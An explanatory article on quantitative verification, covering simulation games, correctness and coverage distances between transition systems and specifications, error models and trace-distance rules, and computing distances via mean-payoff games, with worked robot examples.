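# Measuring how far a system is from its specification: simulation distances, quantitative refinement and model measuring

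## Systems, specifications and the yes-or-no check

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system, such as a program, a circuit or a robot's controller, satisfies its specification, which is a precise description of the permitted behaviour. A verifier, the software that carries out the check, normally answers yes or no. Quantitative verification returns a number instead, such as how often the system breaks the specification in the worst case. An engineer can use this number to compare two designs that both fail, or two that both pass. Many of these numbers are based on a yes-or-no check called the simulation game, in which two players move through the system and the specification side by side.

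### Transition systems and traces

Both the system and the specification are usually transition systems. A transition system has a set of states, a finite set of labels, a set of transitions and an initial state. A transition is a triple (s, σ, t), which means that the system can move from state s to state t while an observer sees the label σ. Every state has at least one outgoing transition, so the system never halts. An infinite path from the initial state is a run, the sequence of labels along a run is a trace, and the set of all traces is the system's language.

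*Simulation Distances* (Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, 2010) illustrates its method with a small specification, S1. It has the states 0, 1 and 2 and starts in 0. The label b leads from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and the label a leads from every state back to 0. State 2 has no transition labelled b, so S1 allows at most two b's in a row. If b means "move" and a means "check the battery", S1 describes a robot that may move at most twice between checks, and the state number is the number of moves since the last check.

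That paper and Radhakrishna (2014), in *Quantitative Specifications for Verification and Synthesis*, his doctoral thesis, compare S1 with several implementations, among them these four:

| Implementation | Transitions | Behaviour | Satisfies S1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | one state with an a-loop | checks the battery forever, never moves | yes |
| I2 | b from 0 to 1; a from 0 and from 1 to 0 | at most one move between checks | yes |
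| I3 | one state with a b-loop | moves forever, never checks | no |
| I4 | b from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3; a from 3 to 0 | three moves, one check, and so on | no |

### Inclusion and simulation

The most direct meaning of "satisfies" is language inclusion, which requires every trace of the implementation to also be a trace of the specification. I4 has a single trace, bbba repeated forever, which is not a trace of S1, so inclusion fails.

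Simulation, which goes back to Robin Milner, compares the two systems state by state. A specification simulates an implementation if there is a relation H between their states with two properties. First, H contains the pair of initial states. Second, whenever H contains (s, s′) and the implementation has a transition from s to t with label σ, the specification has a transition with the same label from s′ to some t′ such that H contains (t, t′). For I2 and S1, the relation {(0,0), (1,1)} has both properties. From (0,0), a leads back to (0,0) and b leads to (1,1). From (1,1), I2 can only do a, which leads both systems back to state 0.

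Simulation implies language inclusion, because the second property lets us copy any run of the implementation into the specification one step at a time. The converse fails. A lift can illustrate Radhakrishna's counterexample. In the implementation, a passenger presses "call", then either "up" or "down", and the cycle begins again. The specification has two separate transitions labelled "call", one leading to a state where only "up" is possible and the other to a state where only "down" is possible. The two systems have exactly the same traces. But in the specification the choice between up and down happens at the "call" step, so no state of the specification can match the implementation's state after "call", where both directions are still possible.

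S1 does not have this problem because it is deterministic. No state has two transitions with the same label, so there is never a wrong transition to pick. The two checks always agree when the specification is deterministic.

The stricter relation is worth accepting because it takes much less computation to check. An algorithm can start with every pair of an implementation state and a specification state, and repeatedly delete any pair where the implementation has a move that the specification cannot match by going to a remaining pair. I4 and S1 form 12 pairs. The algorithm first deletes (0,2), (1,2) and (2,2), because I4 can do b there and S1 cannot. It then deletes (1,1), because its b leads to (2,2), and after that (0,0). Simulation fails because (0,0) is the pair of initial states. Every pass deletes at least one pair or ends the procedure, so the running time is polynomial in the size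 of the two systems.

Language inclusion takes more work to check because a nondeterministic specification may be in any of several states after a given sequence of labels, and the standard algorithm has to track the whole set. With 30 specification states, each implementation state can be paired with 30 single states, but with more than a billion sets of states. Inclusion is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. *A Theory of Hanoi Omega-Automata and Games* (2026) proves this for a current automaton format, even in the simple case where a run only has to stay within safe states. *Quantitative reactive modeling and verification* (Henzinger, 2013) reports that when transitions carry numerical weights and the value of a run is their long-run average, no algorithm can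 decide the corresponding inclusion problem in general.

The saving brings false alarms, because a failed simulation check does not prove a violation, although a successful one does prove inclusion. *Multi-Buffer Simulations for Trace Language Inclusion* (2016) describes pairs like the lift as very easy to construct. *Efficient reduction of nondeterministic automata with application to language inclusion testing* (2017) reduces false alarms with "lookahead" simulations, in which the matching player sees some of the opponent's next moves. Simulation is also still used as a proof technique. *Almost Fair Simulations* (2026) adapts it to automata that must visit certain states infinitely often, a condition that plain simulation ignores.

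### The simulation game

Simulation can be described equivalently as a game. In each round, Player 1 picks a transition of the implementation, and Player 2 must answer with a transition of the specification that has the same label. If Player 2 has no answer, the play enters an error state and stays there. Player 1 wins by reaching the error state, and Player 2 wins if the play goes on forever without reaching it. One sentence in *Simulation Distances* reverses these aims, but *Quantitative Simulation Games*, a companion article by Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, states them correctly.

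A position of the game records the state of the implementation, the state of the specification and the label that Player 2 still has to match, if any. A strategy is a rule that selects a player's next move after every possible history of the play. The specification simulates the implementation exactly when Player 2 has a winning strategy, one that works against everything Player 1 might do. Here is the play for I4 and S1:

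1. Both systems are in state 0. Player 1 plays b and takes I4 to state 1. Player 2 answers with b and takes S1 to state 1.
2. Player 1 plays b again, to state 2. Player 2 answers with b, also to state 2.
3. Player 1 plays b a third time, to state 3. The only transition of S1 from state 2 has the label a, so Player 2 has no answer and Player 1 wins.

If I2 replaces I4, Player 1 has to play *a* after every *b*. S1 never gets past state 1, and Player 2 can answer forever.

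### Where a yes or no falls short

If Player 1 uses I3 instead of I4, the play is again b, b, b and ends in the third round. I4 would have checked the battery at the next step and I3 never checks it, but the game ends before this difference can affect the result. How rare the failure is doesn't affect the result either. A robot with all the runs of S1, plus one on which it moves three times in a row at the start and then obeys the rule forever, gets the same "no" as I3.

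The yes-or-no check also fails to distinguish between correct systems. I1 gets the same "yes" as I2, although a robot that only checks its battery is useless. Henzinger (2010), in *From boolean to quantitative notions of correctness*, gives the example of a requirement that every request to a system be granted. Among the systems that meet it, an engineer may prefer those that grant requests quickly or issue few unnecessary grants, and among those that violate it, the ones that serve a greater fraction of requests in the long run. He notes that adding times or probabilities to the model does not remove the problem, since a timed system still either satisfies or violates its timing requirement.

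If a specification is too weak to capture an engineer's preferences, she can add stricter rules, but these may need rewriting when another requirement is added. Radhakrishna considers a designer who wants no unnecessary grants and so adds two rules: no grant before the first request, and after each grant no further one until the next request. If the system must later also give at least one grant every 100 steps, to keep it live, the designer has to rewrite both rules with an exception. A penalty for each unnecessary grant would have expressed the preference directly and needed no change. Stricter rules can also conflict. If two kinds of request each need their own grant in the same step, and the two grants must never coincide, then no system satisfies the specification and every candidate fails the check, even one that shares out the grants sensibly.

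The idea of grading systems has several origins. Researchers on probabilistic processes had already generalised bisimulation, a two-way relative of simulation, from a relation to a metric when de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar published *Discounting the future in systems theory* (2003). They borrowed discounting from economics because a possible bug in the far future is less troubling than one today. In their theory, a small perturbation of a system causes only a small change in the value of its properties, whereas it can reverse a yes-or-no verdict. *Simulation-Based Graph Similarity* (2006) then derived a graded similarity measure from simulation. In January 2010 Henzinger called for replacing Boolean correctness with directed metrics, distances that may differ according to the direction of measurement, and the simulation distances of Černý and colleagues followed. In 2013 Henzinger judged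 that the earlier process metrics had had little practical impact, and argued for starting with plain finite automata instead of probabilistic or continuous systems. More recently, *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) builds a theory that takes any distance between traces as input, and *Quantitative Language Automata* (2025) assigns values to whole sets of executions.

### Weighted games and their value

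To get a number from a game, we assign a weight to every move. Player 1 tries to maximize the value of the play, and Player 2 tries to minimize it. A play never ends, so it produces an infinite sequence of weights v₀, v₁, v₂, …, which some rule must turn into a single value.

The limit average is the long-run average cost per move:

LimAvg = lim inf (as n → ∞) of (v₀ + v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁) / n

The lim inf is needed because the averages of some sequences oscillate forever and have no limit. It is the lowest level to which the averages keep returning. If the averages converge, it equals their limit.

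The discounted sum multiplies each later weight by a further factor λ between 0 and 1:

Disc = v₀ + λv₁ + λ²v₂ + …

Radhakrishna uses this form, while Černý and colleagues multiply the total by 1 − λ, so that weights between 0 and 1 give a result between 0 and 1. Anyone who compares published values has to know which form is in use; at λ = 0.9 they differ by a factor of ten. Three sequences show how the rules behave:

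| Weights | Limit average | Discounted sum, λ = 0.9 | The same times 1 − λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, repeated forever | 1/3 | 2.99 | 0.299 |
| 1 ten times, then 0 forever | 0 | 6.51 | 0.651 |
| 0 ten times, then 1 forever | 1 | 3.49 | 0.349 |

The limit average and the discounted sum rank the last two rows in opposite orders. Ten early errors don't affect the limit average, because no finite number of errors does, but the discounted sum gives them a larger distance than a failure that starts late and never stops. Henzinger associates the discounted sum with quantities such as the time to a failure, and the limit average with the mean time between failures. Neither order is wrong, because which of these quantities matters depends on the system.

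The value of a game is the highest cost that Player 1 can guarantee against every strategy of Player 2. In symbols it is the supremum, over the strategies of Player 1, of the infimum, over the strategies of Player 2, of the cost of the resulting play. A small example with the limit average:

- Player 1 moves once, to the left or to the right.
- On the left, Player 2 chooses at every step between a loop of cost 1 and a loop of cost 4, and will always take 1.
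- On the right, the loops cost 2 and 3, and Player 2 will always take 2. Player 1 therefore goes right, and the value is 2.

For the limit average and the discounted sum, the highest value Player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest value to which Player 2 can hold the play. In both cases, each player also has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position. The value is a worst case, because Player 1 always picks the most damaging run. Henzinger defends this choice for software, arguing that probabilities for an individual program's inputs are hard to justify.

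The simulation game for the robot described earlier fits this scheme if every ordinary move has weight 0 and every step in the error state has weight 1. Its limit-average value is then 0 for I1 and I2 and 1 for I3 and I4, which repeats the yes-or-no result as numbers. To get values in between, the game must let a player who has no legal move take a penalty and continue. The correctness, coverage and robustness distances differ in which player is penalized and for what.

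## Deciding what counts as an error and how errors add up

When the robot I4 makes its third move in a row, Player 2 has no legal answer in S1. For the game to continue, we must decide what Player 2 may do instead and how large the penalty is. The distance depends on these decisions as much as on the specification, and a different choice can change which of two robots is closer to the specification.

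### The correctness distance

Černý and colleagues (2010; journal version 2012) let Player 2 take a transition of the specification but give it a wrong label. For every transition (s, σ, t) of the specification, this "output modification" adds a transition (s, α, t) for every other label α. The original transitions have weight 0 and the added ones weight 2. Since every state has an outgoing transition, Player 2 can now answer any move, and no play ends in the error state.

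The correctness distance from an implementation to a specification is the value of a simulation game. Player 1 moves through the unchanged implementation, where every move has weight 0, and Player 2 moves through the modified specification, where each error has weight 2. The weight is 2 because the limit average divides by the number of moves, and each round has two moves, one by each player. The value is therefore the average number of errors per round, so an error in every round gives a value of 1.

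The robot I5 repeats four moves and one check, bbbba. Against S1, the first cycle goes like this:

| Round | Label from I5 | Player 2's transition in S1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | b | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 | b | 2 to 0, which should have the label a | 2 |
| 4 | b | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 5 | a | 1 to 0 | 0 |

The cost is 2 over ten moves, so the distance is 1/5. Player 2 can't do better, because S1 has no legal path with three b's in a row, so any three consecutive b's must contain an error. The same argument gives the other published values. I4 repeats bbba, which forces one error every four rounds, so its distance is 1/4. I3 plays b forever, and Player 2 cycles through states 0, 1 and 2 with an error on every third step, so its distance is 1/3.

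A correct implementation always has distance 0. With the limit average, an incorrect implementation can also have distance 0, for example a robot that can break the rule once at the start and then obeys it forever. The discounted distance is positive for this robot, and it is 0 only if the specification simulates the implementation.

The correctness distance is a directed metric. The distance from a system to itself is 0 because Player 2 can copy every move. The triangle inequality says that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Černý and colleagues prove it by combining two of Player 2's strategies, one for answering A's moves in B and one for answering B's moves in C. When Player 1 makes a move labeled σ in A, Player 2 looks up her reply in B. She then looks up her reply in C to the label that the transition in B really has, which differs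 from σ if the first reply was an error. She takes this transition in C, but with the label σ. Her move counts as an error only if at least one of the two replies was an error. An engineer can therefore add up distances along a chain of designs. For example, if the code is within 1/10 of a model and the model is within 1/20 of the specification, the code is within 3/20 of the specification.

### The coverage distance

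I1, the robot that only checks its battery, has correctness distance 0. The coverage distance reveals what is missing by exchanging the roles. Player 1 moves through the specification, and Player 2 has to match each move in the implementation, using wrong labels at weight 2 where necessary. The coverage distance of an implementation is thus the correctness distance from the specification to the implementation. The table in *Simulation Distances* has the specification in its first column, although the definitions put the implementation there. Sorted by role, the published limit-average values against S1 are:

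| Implementation | Correctness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| S1 itself | 0 | 0 |
| I1 (only checks) | 0 | 2/3 |
| I2 (at most one move between checks) | 0 | 1/3 |
| I3 (only moves) | 1/3 | 1 |
| I4 (three moves, one check) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| I5 (four moves, one check) | 1/5 | 4/5 |

Against I1, Player 1 repeats bba, which forces Player 2 to put the label b on the a-loop in two of every three rounds. Against I2, the same trace forces one error every three rounds. I3 never checks, so Player 1 can play a forever and force an error in every round.

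The last two coverage values don't follow from the definition. Player 1 gets 3/4 against I4 by playing a forever, since I4 matches one a in four. But Player 1 can see which state I4 is in, so he can play a three times and then b when I4 is due to check its battery. S1 permits the trace aaab repeated forever, and I4 has only one transition in each state, so Player 2 makes an error in every round and the value is 1. Repeating the trace aaaab gives a value of 1 for I5 in the same way.

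Coverage is a worst case over the traces of the specification, and it shouldn't be read as the share of permitted behaviours that an implementation has. I1 has one trace out of infinitely many and still scores 2/3. Nor is a positive value always a defect. A specification often leaves choices open so that the implementer can settle them, and settling them can raise the coverage distance. The measure is most useful where a missing behaviour is a loss to someone. In their companion article, Černý and colleagues use it to find out how much of the input for which a specification defines an output an implementation actually handles. (Their robustness distance, which grades correct systems by the faults they absorb, needs a different game.)

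### Why four moves in a row score better than three

I5 drives further without a check than I4 does, and yet its correctness distance is smaller. Černý and colleagues call this surprising and explain that the distance reflects how often the specification has to err in the long run. The effect isn't limited to these two robots. Consider a robot that repeats n moves and one check. The formula below is a calculation from the definitions and not a published result. Any three b's in a row must contain an error, and Player 2 never needs more errors than that, so a cycle of n + 1 rounds costs ⌊n/3⌋ errors (n/3 rounded down):

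score(n) = ⌊n/3⌋ / (n + 1)

Five moves in a row score 1/6 and eight score 2/9, both better than the 1/4 for three. Eleven also score 1/4. The score stays below 1/3 however far the robot drives.

One cause is the transition that Player 2 uses for the illegal move. It leads from state 2 back to state 0, and in S1 it represents a battery check. Player 2 incurs one error, and S1 then permits two more moves, as if the robot had checked its battery. The other cause is the average, which divides that one error by a longer cycle. A robot that moves three times and then checks its battery 97 times scores only 1/100.

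Discounting doesn't remove the anomaly. Suppose each error counts 1 and each round multiplies later errors by a further factor μ. (The game itself discounts every move, so μ = λ², and both totals below change by the same constant.) The errors of I4 occur in rounds 3, 7, 11 and so on, and those of I5 in rounds 3, 8, 13 and so on:

I4: μ² + μ⁶ + μ¹⁰ + … = μ² / (1 − μ⁴)

I5: μ² + μ⁷ + μ¹² + … = μ² / (1 − μ⁵)

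At μ = 0.9, the totals are 2.36 for I4 and 1.98 for I5. I5 has the smaller distance for every discount factor μ between 0 and 1, because μ⁵ is smaller than μ⁴.

What helps is a different error model. Suppose Player 2 may no longer put wrong labels on transitions, but may leave S1 in its current state and ignore the robot's move, again at weight 2. S1 then waits in state 2 until the robot checks its battery, and every b beyond the second costs one error. For n ≥ 2 this gives, again by calculation from the definitions,

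score(n) = (n − 2) / (n + 1)

Three, four and five moves in a row now score 1/4, 2/5 and 1/2. The score rises with every move and approaches 1, the score of the robot that never checks. But only the first cause is gone. The robot with 97 checks after its three moves still scores 1/100, because that low score comes from the averaging, not from the error model.

### Wrong, surplus and missing steps

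The output modification treats the robot's error as the substitution of a move for a check, and the second model treats it as the insertion of an extra move. We can also treat it as the deletion of a check. To model this, we let Player 2 take one step of the specification silently, at weight 2, before she gives a matching answer. On the third b, she silently takes the missing a from state 2 to state 0 and then answers with b from 0 to 1. The fifth, seventh and ninth b each add another error, so the score is ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ / (n + 1).

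All three models fit the framework of Černý and colleagues, which lets a user add transitions, or replace every state by a small graph, as long as the original transitions remain. These are the scores for a robot that makes n moves between checks:

| Moves between checks | Substitutions | Insertions (surplus moves) | Deletions (missing checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
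| 5 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 2/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| never checks | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The models give the same result only in the I4 row, so testing I4 alone would not show that the choice of model matters. Only counting surplus moves ranks the five robots as most people would expect.

Substitution suits systems in which every step has a fixed place, such as a transmission where noise flips a bit without shifting the later ones. It also requires no knowledge of the application, since labels can be exchanged in any transition system. Insertion is better if each additional step does harm, as for a robot with a draining battery. Deletion suits obligations such as inspections, where missing one does the harm and what happens in between matters little.

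Allowing all three edits can lower the distance but never raise it, because Player 2 picks the description of each deviation with the smallest total penalty. The anomaly returns if she may either ignore a surplus move or put a wrong label on a transition, with the same penalty for both. One wrong label makes two more moves legal, which saves her from ignoring three moves. Its penalty must therefore be at least three times that of ignoring a move before she has no reason to use it.

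### Giving errors different prices

*Interface Simulation Distances* (Černý, Chmelík and colleagues, 2012) replaces the single penalty used so far for every error with a table M. The entry M(a, b) is Player 2's penalty for using a transition labelled a as if it were labelled b, and it is either a whole number or a mark that forbids the substitution. If the specification has several suitable transitions between the same two states, the one with the lowest penalty counts. If Player 2's only reply would be a forbidden substitution, the play enters the error state, where every further move incurs the highest penalty in the table. Under the limit average, one forbidden error is therefore as bad as an endless series of the worst permitted ones.

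In the table, M(a, a) must be 0, and M(a, c) must not exceed M(a, b) + M(b, c). Without the second condition, the triangle inequality can fail. For example, if the table assigns 5 to exchanging "check" for "move", but only 1 each to exchanging "check" for "wait" and "wait" for "move", then the distances through an intermediate design can add up to 2 where the direct comparison gives 5.

The same paper also covers components with inputs and outputs, which can err by refusing an input the requirement accepts or by producing an output it excludes. Player 1 therefore takes inputs from the requirement and outputs from the component. In one example, a designer needs a component that accepts inputs a and b, answers a with c or e, and answers b with c or d. A vendor offers one that accepts only a and answers with c or e. Player 1 sends b, which the component can't accept, and then picks the output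 e, which the requirement doesn't allow after b. With a penalty of 1 per exchange, Player 2 errs at every step and the distance is 1. The distance falls to 1/2 if the vendor makes the component accept b as well, or if the component answers only with c. Ordinary simulation would give the original component a distance of 0, because it doesn't count the refused input.

Some prices depend on what happened earlier, and a table of label pairs can't express them. Černý, Gopi and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesis from Incompatible Specifications*, let the engineer supply the error model as a finite-state machine of its own. Their example is the conflict from the previous section, in which two requests can need separate grants in the same step. One specification covers the requests of Process 1 and the other those of Process 2. The error model charges 1 for each step in which a request is waiting and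 1 for each grant that nobody needs. It needs states because it has to remember which requests are still waiting. The paper compares three schedulers:

| Scheduler | Distance to first specification | Distance to second specification |
|---|---|---|
| always prefers Process 1 | 0 | 1 |
| alternates grants at every step | 1 | 1 |
| alternates only when both processes ask | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The third scheduler has the smallest maximum distance. An engineer who can tolerate twice as many missed grants for Process 1 as for Process 2 only has to change the penalties, not the two specifications. The same method can express resource use. The engineer writes one rule that forbids sending any data and another that forbids compressing it, then sets the penalty for violating the first in dollars and the second in joules. This is convenient, but it puts much of what the engineer wants into the error model,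 so anyone who reads the resulting distance also needs to see that model.

When labels contain measurements, the penalty for a mismatch can be calculated from them. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* gives the example of a level crossing whose gates must close 60 seconds before the train arrives. A model that guarantees 58 seconds is at distance 2 from this requirement, and one that guarantees only 1 second is at distance 59. The penalty can also apply in only one direction. *The Quantitative Linear-Time–Branching-Time Spectrum* (Fahrenberg and Legay, 2014) describes an ordering of labels in which replacing a label with a better one carries no penalty, but replacing it with a worse one does. An engineer could use such an ordering to let the gates close early without penalty.

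### Maximum, sum or average

Once each step has a price, a rule must combine the prices along a run. Fahrenberg and Legay collect the rules in common use. Let d(σⱼ, τⱼ) be the price at step j for two traces σ and τ, and let λ be a discount factor, where λ = 1 means no discounting:

- The point-wise distance is the largest single difference, the supremum of λʲ d(σⱼ, τⱼ).
- The accumulating distance is the sum of all λʲ d(σⱼ, τⱼ).
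- The limit-average distance is the long-run average of d(σⱼ, τⱼ).
- The maximum-lead distance applies to labels with a numerical part, such as a delay. It adds up the numbers along each trace and takes the largest gap that ever opens between the two totals.
- The Cantor distance is 1/(1 + j), where j is the number of steps before the first difference.

Suppose a device should send a signal every 10 seconds. One device always waits 11 seconds. Another alternates between 15 and 5 seconds. A third waits 30 seconds once, at the start, and then keeps to 10. If the price of a step is the difference in seconds, the formulas give:

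| Device | Point-wise, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 1 | Limit average | Sum, λ = 0.9 | Maximum lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 11 | 1 | infinite | 1 | 10 | infinite |
| 15 and 5 in turn | 5 | infinite | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 30 once, then 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Each device ranks first in at least one column. The maximum is the right rule if a single large deviation does the damage, as when a receiver times out after 25 seconds of silence. It is useless for labels that are either right or wrong, because it then shows only whether the system ever makes an error. The undiscounted sum suits permanent damage, but it is infinite for any system that keeps making errors at a steady rate, so it can't compare two such systems. The maximum lead suits a clock that has to stay synchronized with another, since a constant error of one second per signal eventually puts them hours apart. The Cantor distance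 is enough if the first error ends the mission.

The limit average suits a system that runs indefinitely and whose errors are individually tolerable. It is unaffected by sufficiently rare events, which can be useful or misleading. Černý and colleagues give an example with a liveness condition, which requires something to happen infinitely often. Player 2 can take a route with an error rate of 1/2 or one with an error rate of 1, but must take the second route infinitely often to satisfy the condition. She does so at longer and longer intervals, so the distance is 1/2, the same as it would be without the condition. This strategy requires unlimited memory. With a memory of size m, she gets a distance of 1/2 + 1/(2m).

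The limit average also has a technical weakness. Its definition uses the lim inf, so it can violate the triangle inequality. Take one trace that is all a's, another that is all b's, and a third that alternates between blocks of a's and blocks of b's, with each block so much longer than everything before it that the average difference from either of the other traces keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0. The third trace then has distance 0 from both of the others, but those two differ at every step and have distance 1. The proof by Černý and colleagues avoids the problem by using strategies with finite memory, for which the averages converge. For a distance between arbitrary traces, the lim sup is the safer choice.

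*A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* proves that with a discount factor below 1, the point-wise, accumulating and maximum-lead distances are within constant multiples of one another. If one of them is close to 0, so are the others. Without discounting, this is no longer guaranteed. Even with discounting, the rules can still rank two systems differently. With λ = 0.9, the device that alternates between 15 and 5 seconds has a point-wise distance of 5 and a discounted sum of 50, while the device with the single long delay has 20 for both, so the point-wise rule ranks the alternating device as closer to the specification and the accumulating rule ranks it as further away.

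### From trace inclusion to bisimulation

Researchers developed the theory of most of these distances for one rule at a time. Fahrenberg and Legay argue that the way of measuring should be an input to the verification problem, just as the system is, because engineers in different fields will keep measuring differently. Their game works with any trace distance that is 0 from a trace to itself, satisfies the triangle inequality and is infinite for traces of different lengths. The two players build two paths by choosing transitions from two starting states, and the value of the play is the distance between the paths' traces. Player 2 may answer with any transition, and the trace distance accounts for any wrong label. If each wrong label counts as 1 and the rule is the limit average, the simulation version of this game gives the correctness distance.

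What remains to be decided is how much freedom Player 1 has. Each restriction gives a different distance between systems:

| What Player 1 may do | Resulting distance |
|---|---|
| fix a whole run of one system without seeing any replies | trace inclusion |
| choose each move after seeing the replies, in one system only | simulation |
| also change to the other system, up to k − 1 times | k-nested simulation |
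| change systems as often as he likes | bisimulation |

More freedom for Player 1 can only raise the distance, so the values increase down the table. In the trace-inclusion case, the distance is the supremum, over all traces σ of the implementation, of the infimum of d(σ, τ) over all traces τ of the specification. This is how far the worst trace of the implementation is from its nearest permitted trace. If the trace distance is 0 for equal traces and infinite for all others, the game reproduces the yes-or-no relations in Rob van Glabbeek's "linear-time–branching-time spectrum", a classification of the ways two processes can count as equivalent. Every other trace distance gives graded versions of these relations.

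An example in *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* shows how much Player 2 gains from knowing Player 1's moves in advance. One system produces 3 and then either 11 or 5. The other produces either 3 and then 5, or 4 and then 15. Both then return to the start. In trace inclusion, Player 2 knows in advance when 11 will follow 3, so she answers with 4, 15, and the differences are 1 and 4. In the simulation game, she must answer the 3 before she sees the next number. If she chose 4, Player 1 would continue with 5 against her 15, a difference of 10, so she chooses 3 and accepts a later difference of 6. With λ = 0.9, the point-wise distance is 3.6 for trace inclusion and 5.4 for simulation, and the discounted sums are about 17.0 and 19.9.

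The correctness distance can also be positive when the trace-inclusion distance is 0. The specification of the lift in the previous section permits every trace of the implementation, so the trace-inclusion distance is 0 under any of these rules. In the simulation game, however, Player 1 always presses the button that Player 2 has not prepared for. Player 2 therefore makes one error in every two rounds, and the correctness distance is 1/2. Fahrenberg and Legay prove a more general result for any trace distance that separates different traces, under a mild technical condition on the games. For any two distances in their spectrum, some pairs of systems are close under one but not under the other.

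Trace inclusion is the most faithful choice when a specification only lists permitted behaviours, but even its yes-or-no version takes a lot of computation to check. The simulation distance can be larger than the trace-inclusion distance, as it is for the lift, but never smaller. The two distances can differ even for a deterministic specification, where the yes-or-no checks agree, because Player 2 still has to choose among the transitions she can mislabel. Bisimulation suits systems meant to be interchangeable, such as an optimised circuit and the older one it replaces. It is a poor measure of an implementation against a loose specification, because Player 1 can move in the specification and require Player 2 to match behaviour that the implementer was free to leave out. The cautious robot I2, for example, has a simulation distance of 0 from S1 but a bisimulation distance of at least 1/3.

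## Computing the distance

Once an engineer has chosen an error model and a rule for adding up errors, the distance is the value of a finite game. A program can compute it in four steps:

1. It combines the implementation and the specification into one game graph, the product game.
2. It gives every move a weight, which is 0 for ordinary moves and positive for errors.
3. It solves the game, which yields the value.
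4. It extracts an optimal strategy for each player. Player 1's strategy gives a worst-case run of the implementation, and Player 2's gives the best way for the specification to match that run.

### The product game

The product game has the same positions as the simulation game. From (i, s), where i is a state of the implementation and s a state of the specification, Player 1 chooses a transition from i to i′ with label σ, which leads to (i′, σ, s). Player 2 replies with a transition from s to s′, which leads to (i′, s′). Under the output modification, her reply has weight 2 if she mislabels the transition and 0 otherwise.

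For I4, the robot that repeats bbba, and the specification S1, Player 1 has 4 × 3 = 12 positions. I4 has only one transition in each state, so Player 2 also has 12 positions. In (3, b, 2), for example, I4 has just made its third b in a row and S1 is in state 2. Player 2's only transition leads to state 0 and has the label a, so she incurs a penalty of 2 and the game continues from (3, 0).

### Value iteration by hand

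Value iteration solves the game for one round, then for two, and so on. Let vₖ(i, s) be the number of errors that Player 1 can force in k rounds from the position (i, s). Counting one error per round is the same as averaging a weight of 2 over two moves. We start with v₀ = 0 everywhere and compute

vₖ₊₁(i, s) = max over Player 1's moves of the min over Player 2's replies of [c + vₖ(i′, s′)],

where c is 1 if the reply is an error and 0 otherwise. Against I4 the maximum is trivial, because Player 1 never has a choice. Each cell below has three numbers, for S1 in state 0, 1 and 2:

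| State of I4 | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds | 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (next: b) | 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 |
| 1 (next: b) | 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 2 2 | 1 2 2 |
| 2 (next: b) | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 1 2 | 1 1 2 | 1 1 2 |
| 3 (next: a) | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
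| Average from the start | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 2/7 |

If Player 2 answers b correctly from the initial position (0, 0) with three rounds to go, the game reaches (1, 1), where the two-round column shows one error. If she mislabels the loop at state 0 instead, she makes an error now and reaches (1, 0), where the column shows none. The total is 1 either way, so she can delay the error but can't avoid it.

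The averages continue with 1/4, 2/9, 1/5 and 3/11. After n rounds, the average is within 1/(2n) of 1/4. We can also prove from the table that the limit is exactly 1/4. Every entry in the seven-round column is 1 larger than the same entry in the three-round column. Adding a constant to all entries doesn't affect any later choice, so the entries rise by 1 every four rounds forever.

This argument gives a test for stopping early. If every entry rises by at least c and at most C over m rounds, the distance is between c/m and C/m. In the first four rounds no entry rises by more than 1, so the distance is at most 1/4. The two bounds meet only if all positions have the same value, so a gap remains if an early choice can lead into parts of the game with different error rates.

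A program can find an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position by removing one of a player's moves and solving the game again. It keeps the removal if the value hasn't changed, and repeats this until the player has one move left in each position. When both players follow such strategies, some position eventually recurs and the play repeats from there, so the worst-case run can be described finitely as a starting segment followed by a loop. Against I4, one best matching takes S1 through states 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0, with the error on the third step. For a robot that is free to move or check at every step, Player 1 would play b forever, and the loop would have an error on every third b.

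### How the running time grows

A game whose value is a limit average is called a mean-payoff game. Deciding whether its value reaches a given threshold is in NP ∩ co-NP, so both a "yes" and a "no" have short proofs. The proof is an optimal strategy for one of the players. Once we fix that strategy, the other player only has to find the best cycle in a graph, which can be done in polynomial time. In 2010, Černý and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games in general, and *Computing Branching Distances Using Quantitative Games* (Fahrenberg, Legay and Quaas, 2019) still lists the complexity of limit-average distances as NP ∩ co-NP.

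The correctness, coverage and robustness distances are easier because their weights are constant. The standard algorithm, by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson, is value iteration with a guaranteed stopping point. Suppose the game has n positions and the largest weight is W. Optimal play ends in a cycle of at most n moves, so the value is a fraction with a denominator of at most n, and two different fractions like this are more than 1/n² apart. After k moves, the average is within 2nW/k of the value. With k = 4n³W, the error is at most 1/(2n²), so only one fraction is close enough to be the value. The running time is polynomial in W, but not in the number of digits of W. This makes no difference when W is 2, but if an engineer sets a penalty of one million, the bound grows by a factor of 500,000, even though the number takes only 20 bits to write.

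For two systems with state sets S and S′ and transition sets E and E′, Černý and colleagues state the bound

O((|S||S′|)³ · (|E||S′| + |E′||S|)).

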